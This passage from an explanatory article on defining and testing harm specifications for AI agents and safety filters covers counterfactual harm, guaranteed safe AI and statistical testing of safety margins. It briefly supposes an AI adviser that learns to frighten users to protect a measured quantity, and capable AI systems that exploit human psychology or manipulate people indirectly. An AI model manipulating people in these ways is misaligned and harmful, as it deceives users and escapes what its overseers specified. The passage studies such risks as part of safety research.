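ReGuard intervened in 62% of steps with the first driver and 72% with the second. When it gave advice at every step, it only slightly outperformed its untrained base model with the cooperative driver (84.9% against 82.4%) but clearly outperformed it with the other (53.3% against 42.9%).

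The adviser persuaded the second driver by stressing the danger and writing the instruction in capitals. It had been told that urgency was necessary, and the danger was real. But the margin measured only the car's position, so it would not have penalized needless alarm. An adviser that learned from a bank balance in the same way might learn to frighten its users whenever that protected the balance.

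Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for their filter, which handles only one fixed definition of failure. Training it requires a simulator that produces reliable outcomes, and they call building one an open challenge for many kinds of agent. A shopping cart's total is easy to simulate, but simulating humiliation would require a model of the person being humiliated.

### Harms without a meter

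A bank balance is unusually convenient to protect because it has a unit, the bank records it, and the user can set a minimum. Losing $10 to fraud lowers it as much as losing $10 on a bad purchase.

Humiliation has no such record, and people often hide it. Manipulation is even harder to measure, because someone whom an agent has manipulated may report being pleased with the result, which gives the signal the wrong sign. A loss of privacy may have no observable effect for years. Aviation authorities and diabetes researchers could agree on thresholds because they had a measurable precursor of the harm and evidence linking the two. Several obstacles hinder a similar agreement for these harms.

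Teasing becomes humiliation by degrees, so any boundary between them will separate two nearly identical remarks. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) suggest replacing the boundary with an interval. Outcomes below it are harms, those above it are benefits, and those inside it are neither. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring a present worth $15 to $20, a cheaper one counts as a harm and a more expensive one as a benefit. This removes the sudden jump from harm to benefit, but the designer now has to set two boundaries.

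Suppose an agent is about to post a joke, and three people who will see it would give it margins of 2, 1 and −3. The average is zero, a majority vote would allow the joke, and taking the minimum would forbid it. These rules differ on whose objection counts, and no measurement can settle which rule is right. Letting users state their own needs helps when an agent affects only its user, but an agent that posts in public also affects people it has never asked. Even labellers of chatbot responses, who had written guidelines and no personal stake, often disagreed about which of two responses was worse.

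Taking the minimum of several margins prevents a gain in money from making up for an injury. This works well as long as some action keeps every margin positive. If every available action makes at least one margin negative, the program has to compare, say, −0.2 for a debt with −0.3 for an embarrassment, and its choice depends on how each margin is scaled.

Adding harms together raises a different problem, which Beckers and colleagues take from the philosopher Norcross. Most people think one premature death is worse than five million moderate headaches. They also think five million headaches are worse than five million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since people readily take that risk by driving to a shop for painkillers. But if a gas leak exposes five million people to the same risk, the expected toll is five deaths, which seems worse than one. This ranking is circular,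 so no set of numbers can reproduce it.

Beckers and colleagues reply that people perceive the two risks differently. Drivers treat a familiar risk as zero, while an unfamiliar gas seems more dangerous than it is. Weighting each probability to reflect this removes the circle, but the designer must then decide whether an AI agent should copy the way people misjudge small risks. The weights also don't stop enough headaches from outweighing a death. To prevent that, the paper relies on special protection for small groups.

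Discounting gives distant harms almost no weight. An agent that publishes someone's address today may make a burglary possible next year, long after any training run would have ended. Actions that are each acceptable can also cause harm together. If a hundred agents each reveal one harmless fact about a person, the combined facts may identify that person, even though every agent's margin stayed positive.

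Pooled harm may also fall unevenly. Beckers and colleagues describe a policy that does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The total is 1,000 whether the victims are chosen at random or all belong to one poor community. They propose adding a penalty when a protected group's average harm exceeds the population's average by more than a set amount. If the victims make up an entire community of 1,000, that community's average harm is 1, compared with 0.01 for the population. Someone must list the protected groups in advance and choose the size of the penalty.

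### Worse than what?

Whether an agent has harmed someone financially depends on what their bank balance would have been without the agent, but a margin on the balance only compares it with a fixed threshold. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, show why this matters with the example of an investor called Alice, who has put $80 into shares and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that is certain to add $10.

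An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a possible loss of $100 into one of $2,000. An assistant that also penalises variability may shrink or cancel the investment, but it never chooses the free $10. It treats losses that the market would have caused anyway as if it had caused them. A margin on Alice's balance also fails to distinguish between these two kinds of loss.

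Richens and colleagues therefore compare each outcome with what would have happened under a default action, such as leaving the investment alone:

harm = average of max{0, utility under the default − actual utility}.

The average covers the ways things could have gone under the default, given what actually happened. The agent then maximises utility − λ × harm, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. A proof shows that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on what happened can lead the agent to make a bad choice after some change in the environment. The agent may choose an action even though another is less harmful and at least as useful on average. This result also applies to objectives learned from human feedback.

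The definition is usable when a good causal model exists. For the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues used a default of giving no drug. They calculated that a dose slightly below the most effective one would cause 90% less expected harm and lose only 2% of the benefit.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default *utility*, the level of well-being that a person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative would have led to a better outcome. Not tipping a waiter is therefore a harm in the United States but not in a country where nobody tips. The paper also uses a broader notion of cause. If a heart attack kills a man a moment before a cannonball would have, the heart attack still harms him.

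The two accounts differ over a case that Richens and colleagues introduced. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 20% of patients die. The table gives the share of patients whom each choice harms. Beckers and colleagues didn't work out the no-treatment figure in the last column. It comes from applying their method, including their assumption that the effects are independent.

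| Choice | Patients who die | Harmed, by Richens and colleagues | Harmed, by Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with a default of no treatment. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, so it harms nobody. Half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of the patients who receive it.

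Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default utility and compare each choice with all the others. Of the 20% of patients who die after treatment 1, four fifths would have survived with treatment 2, so 16% of patients count. Treatment 2 itself kills everyone who dies after receiving it, so all 20% count, including those the disease would have killed.

Beckers and colleagues object that, on the account given by Richens and colleagues, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so leaving patients untreated looks better than treatment 2. But the full rule of Richens and colleagues also counts utility. With survival worth 1, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so no treatment scores higher only if λ is above 3. Richens and colleagues also reply that the default should depend on the question. If guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor neglects to give it, treatment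 1 is the default, and the neglect harms 30% of patients. They object in turn to the claim that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because no patient does worse with it than without it, and doctors would call it less effective for some patients rather than harmful.

Each account fits a different use. Medicine normally reports a drug's risks by comparison with no treatment, while comparison with the best alternative suits a doctor who could have known which treatment would work. An engineer has to pick one before training, and the choice changes which action the agent prefers. The time needed to compute the second kind of harm can also grow exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect realistic models to be small enough for this to be practical, but Richens and colleagues think the computation time rules out its use in most machine learning.

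Beckers and colleagues apply their definition of harm to a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. Its driver, Bob, would need up to ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If being uninjured is worth 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the vehicle 0, the car harmed Bob compared with leaving him uninjured but helped him compared with doing nothing. Bob says he could have swerved in time if the car had warned him. Whether the car's action was worse than its alternatives then depends on whether the engineers' model includes "warn Bob" as an option.

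A narrow task can have an obvious baseline for measuring harm, which an agent that runs someone's household lacks. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies tools that help experts classify things, and compares an expert who uses the tool with the same expert working alone. The tool does harm when the expert would have been right without it but is wrong with it. The user sets a limit on how often this may happen on average, and the method looks for settings that stay within it.

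### Can safety rest on a specification of harm?

Supporters of *guaranteed safe AI* want to build safety on this kind of definition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes three components: a formal safety specification, a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a verifier. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the approach among its priorities and accepts guarantees that hold only with a stated probability. It adds that formal world models "remain challenging to construct".

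In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because mistakes in observation, memory, planning or later updates can also lead to unsafe decisions.

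In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that if proofs of physical safety were practical, we should already have some, because they would be worth a great deal of money. Yet no DNA synthesis machine comes with a proof that it can't make smallpox, and no drone comes with a proof that it can't hurt anyone. The argument is stronger for physical harm than for software. One commenter on the post calls the proposals Dickson criticizes wildly unrealistic but strongly supports proofs about code, such as a proof that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions.

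The supporters' best answer, from the same discussion, is that engineers can design systems to be provably safe from the start, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems. This also weakens a recent theoretical objection. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (November 2026) presents an impossibility theorem for gatekeepers that control which programs an AI agent may run. Such a gatekeeper must reject some safe programs, but that may be acceptable if an engineer can rewrite a rejected program until it passes.

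A written specification has another advantage, which the critics' arguments don't undermine. People can read, dispute and correct it, as the aviation committee did when it shrank the well-clear volume. Nobody can do this with a notion of harm that exists only in a network's weights. Better AI should also make the proofs easier to write, although it won't determine what should be proved.

Ammann answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, within about a year of the original proposal. Ammann wrote that the approach is meant for AI systems so capable that people may no longer be safe interacting with them directly, because the systems could model and exploit human psychology. One commenter on the post cited this as something the approach can't handle, and asked how anyone would write a specification that forbids exploiting human psychology, or a model of psychology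 certain to cover every case.

A supporter suggested that the system should influence people's minds only by achieving goals those people agreed to in advance. A critic replied that this would still let a malicious system manipulate people indirectly. Supporters could instead restrict such systems to tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that meets a precise description. That avoids having to define manipulation, and it is probably their strongest position. The critic asked how much economically valuable work such tasks would cover.

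## Testing an encoding before relying on it

A wrong sign in the margin makes every value computed from it unreliable, so a designer should test the margin before testing anything trained on it. The later tests take more computation and catch other errors, such as a badly learned safety value or a policy that can't keep the system as safe as that value implies.

### Checking the sign near the line

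People label a set of situations as acceptable or failed, and the designer compares their labels with the sign of the margin. The situations should lie close to the boundary between acceptable and failed. If 95% of them are easy and the margin classifies all of those correctly, it can misclassify half of the hard ones and still score 97.5%.

People who didn't design the margin should choose the test cases, because designers tend to think of the situations they wrote it for. The engineer who forgot the bumper might test a car 5 metres from the wall and one that has gone through it, and the margin would pass both tests. Somebody who parks the real car with its bumper against the wall would find that the margin is still +1 metre.

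One way to build hard cases is to change a single detail until the label flips. In their comparison of three uses of safety labels, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes in which a ball rolled through a maze with the same position, speed and next action. Only where a block stood differed, which made the action dangerous in one scene and harmless in the other. A filter that used the world model's own latent state rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. It therefore classified exactly half of the scenes correctly, although it missed only 1.8% of the dangerous actions in ordinary recordings.

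Two people should label each case independently. Where they disagree, the line between failure and success is unclear, and no margin can match both labels. The labellers of chatbot responses agreed on 82% of safe-or-unsafe verdicts, so no cost model could match both of two such labellers on more than 82% of responses.

This check covers only what counts as failure now, so the doomed car at 8 metres and 10 m/s passes it.

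### Comparing the safe set with an exact solution

To test the learned safety value, the designer needs a version of the problem small enough to solve on a grid, for example with one obstacle or a simpler model of the robot. Comparing the learned safe set with the one from the grid solution gives a false-safe rate (unsafe states labeled safe) and a false-unsafe rate (safe states labeled unsafe). The designer should report the two rates separately, since false-safe errors cause accidents and false-unsafe errors only reduce performance.

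The report should also give the denominator of each rate. In the earlier test of a simulated car guided by images, false safes were 0.3% of all states, 0.4% of the states the filter classified as safe, and 1.4% of the doomed states.

In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compared several methods with a grid solution for a simulated car with five state variables on a race track. They then used each result in a gradual filter over a racing controller for 100 runs. The last column gives the average number of markers the car passed in runs without a collision.

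| Source of the safety value | False safe | False unsafe | Runs without a collision | Markers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid solution | – | – | 100% | 80 |
| Formula derived by hand (backstepping) | 8.5% | 14.1% | 86% | 61 |
| Simulating a backup controller | 2.4% | 7.2% | 73% | 87 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 5.9% | 99% | 85 |
| Network fitted to the reachability equation | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.6% | 88 |
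| Network trained on a backup controller's runs | 0.0% | 36.8% | 100% | 90 |

Simulating a backup controller marked far fewer unsafe states as safe than the formula did, but the car crashed about twice as often. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause was the smooth approximation they needed in order to use this value in the filter. The last network was by far the most cautious, yet its car passed the most markers, so the states it wrongly rejected can't have mattered much for this task, though they might for another.

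A learned value that agrees with a coarse grid may mislabel the same unsafe states as safe, so the designer should refine the grid until the boundary of the unsafe region stops moving. In *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a grid with cells 27 times as wide as those of the finest grid captured only 51% of the unsafe region found on the finest grid. The next two grids captured 90% and 95%.

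A method can also have low overall error rates and still misplace the boundary. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared boundaries with a reference on 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space of a 40-dimensional test system. One method had a false-safe rate of 0.25%, but its boundary had the wrong number of separate curves on 72% of the slices and was missing on 9%. These errors barely affected the overall rates because such slices take up almost none of a 40-dimensional space, but a robot working in one of those regions would encounter them constantly.

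A grid comparison can't reveal a bad margin, because the grid solution uses the same margin. It also misses errors that appear only in the full-size system. In *VertexCBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) tested 15 simulated systems but could compute grid solutions for only seven, none with more than four state variables.

### Running the policy from states called safe

For larger systems, the designer can start simulated runs in states the program classifies as safe, let the program's own safety policy act, and count the failures. This tests both the policy and the classification, and either can be bad on its own.

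Jang and Xiao found an extreme case with a simulated drone in a room 24 metres square that contained 41 to 59 spheres. One of the methods they tested was DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the differential equation for the safety value. Of the states that DeepReach classified as safe, 99.3% were safe, meaning that at least one of about a thousand trial control sequences avoided every obstacle for a second. But DeepReach's own policy collided when it started from 13% of them. The classification uses the sign of the value, while the policy uses its slope, which can be wrong even where the sign is right. DeepReach had only the training budget used for a much smaller room, so the result is weak evidence of how good the method can be. Still, a designer who had checked only the classification would have missed the policy's collisions and approved it.

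Each run has to last long enough for a failure to happen. The car at 30 metres and 20 m/s will hit the wall even under full braking, but it takes 2 seconds to get there, so a one-second run would be recorded as safe.

The designer should also start runs in states that the program classifies as unsafe, because a program that classifies every state as unsafe never wrongly classifies one as safe. Derajić and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated four-legged robot. They trained the same network in three ways: on the safety equation alone, on the equation plus labels from randomly sampled controls, and on the equation plus labels from their own search, which tries only extreme control settings.

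| Training | States called safe that failed | States called unsafe that stayed safe | State space called safe and confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation only | 99.98% | 0% | 0% |
| Labels from sampled controls | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Labels from extreme controls | 0.07% | 3.1% | 7% |

The network in the second row classified no state as safe, so it had no false safes. Its false-unsafe rate was also perfect, because its policy was too poor to keep the robot safe when starting from any of the test states. On these two rates alone it looks better than the network in the third row, the only useful one, but the last column shows that it isn't. The network that Fontanari and colleagues trained on falls alone likewise missed no failures, because it classified every state as unsafe.

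### Changing the settings

Multiplying the margin by ten or capping its positive values doesn't change the exact safe set, so if the learned set changes, the cause is in the training. When Jang and Xiao changed both their cap and the size of the surrounding area that the network uses, the share of safe states the network missed rose from 0.89% to 1.14%, a small increase that a designer could accept.

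If actions have predictable results, raising the discount factor should only remove states from the safe set, never add them, because discounting can hide a failure but can't make a safe state look unsafe. If each increase still removes many states, the factor is too low.

Training settings can matter even more. Derajić and colleagues' network learns from two errors, its misfit to the safety equation and to the labels. The designer chooses how much weight the equation gets. For a pendulum balanced upright, any weight from 0 to 0.5 gave nearly the same result, with a false-safe rate below 0.3%. At 0.7 the safe set was empty, and at 0.9 it contained only false safes. The equation alone allows useless solutions, such as a constant below every margin, and only the labels rule them out. A designer who had tried only one weight wouldn't know how close it was to one that fails.

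The sweep should also vary the random seed. When Wang and colleagues trained one type of network five times for a harder racing task, four of the networks prevented every collision in 100 runs and the fifth allowed six collisions.

An encoding can pass all these tests and still have the same error in every one. For example, a margin that leaves out the bumper is a metre too large at every discount factor.

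### Measuring over-caution

Varying the threshold requires no retraining and shows how much useful work a filter prevents at each level of protection. Mootz and colleagues measured this in their maze in November 2026. The filter checked each action, a series of five pushes on the ball, and braked instead if it refused the action. The block appeared only in the camera images. The data were 3,000 recorded episodes of random actions, about 17% of which were dangerous.

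The table covers the three uses of safety labels described earlier. Its first row gives the *overlap*, the lower limit on refusals for filters that make one decision per cell. The other rows describe trained filters. The researchers set each filter's threshold so that it should miss a chosen share of dangerous actions.

| | Unchanged world model | World model trained with labels | Separate encoder |
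|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused, 0.2% of dangers missed | 67% | 64% | 28% |
| Safe actions refused, 2% missed | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Safe actions refused, 20% missed | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Dangers due to the block missed, at the 2% setting | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached, at the 2% setting | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The three filters look equally good at the loosest setting, and the differences appear only as the threshold tightens. The fifth row is more worrying. All three filters missed about 2% of dangerous actions overall, but the one on the unchanged world model missed 15% of the dangers caused by the block, because its latent state no longer represented the block. The overall rate hid this because walls caused most of the danger. A designer should therefore break the false-safe rate down by cause.

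Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. The filter with the separate encoder reduced the collision rate to 7%. The other two filters had even fewer collisions, partly because they often stopped the ball altogether.

The study covers one maze and one world model, and its 2% guarantee applies to random actions like those in the recordings, not to the actions a planner chooses. Doubling the number of cells for the latent states reduced the overlap for the separate encoder to 37%, so the overlap isn't an absolute measure of caution.

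### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run, independently of the others. The chance of n clean runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, a designer can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5%. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the largest p that remains is about

3/n.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Some rows of the racing table are based on 100 runs without a failure, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. Derajić and colleagues also tested a real delivery robot, which avoided pedestrians in all 10 trials. That result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% (the approximation is rough for so few trials).

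Wang and colleagues give the general rule. If k of n runs fail, the failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, a test that tolerates one failure needs about 4,700 runs, and one that tolerates two needs about 6,300. The designer has to choose between them before the test starts.

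Much higher confidence requires surprisingly few extra runs. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports how much of the state space a method can verify at a violation rate of at most 1%, with only a 1 in 10 billion chance that an unlucky sample makes the result wrong. At that confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 23, so about 2,300 clean runs are enough.

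The bound depends on how the designer collects the runs:

- They must be independent. If a robot makes 100 runs in each of 30 floor plans, and failure depends mainly on the floor plan, the 3,000 runs are worth little more than 30, and the bound is near 10%.
- They must be fresh. If ten candidate filters all fail once in 1,000 runs and each gets 3,000 trials, there is a 40% chance that at least one has a clean record.
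- They must resemble real use. Fontanari and colleagues had a backup policy take over a hopping robot whenever its predicted chance of success fell below 99%. The robot succeeded in 97.2% of runs, and they attribute the gap to states that were uncommon in the training data.

Even a test that meets all three conditions counts only failures that make the margin negative. The car with the forgotten bumper can touch the wall in each of 3,000 runs without the margin going negative, and the formula would then put its failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

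Somebody therefore has to judge a sample of the clean runs by other means, such as video or a second sensor, without knowing the margin. If they examine 300 randomly chosen runs and find no harm, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the margin misses harm in fewer than 1% of such runs. This bound is ten times weaker than the one from the 3,000 trials, and it limits what the designer can claim about harm. Chatbots and AI agents can cause many harms that no sensor detects, so for them these judgements may be most of the evidence.

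### A reviewer's list

A reviewer can treat an encoding as finished when the designer has supplied:

- the harm in words, the measured quantity, the threshold with its evidence, and any buffer as a separate number;
- the margin's results on cases near the line that outsiders chose, including the cases on which labellers disagreed;
- false-safe and false-unsafe rates against a refined grid, broken down by cause, with the size of the safe set beside them;
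- failure counts for the system's own policy, from states called safe and states called unsafe, in runs long enough for a failure to occur;
- the movement of the boundary under changes of threshold, scale, clipping, discount factor and random seed;
- the number of independent trials on the final version and the bound they support;
- an independent judgement of a sample of runs that the margin counted as clean.
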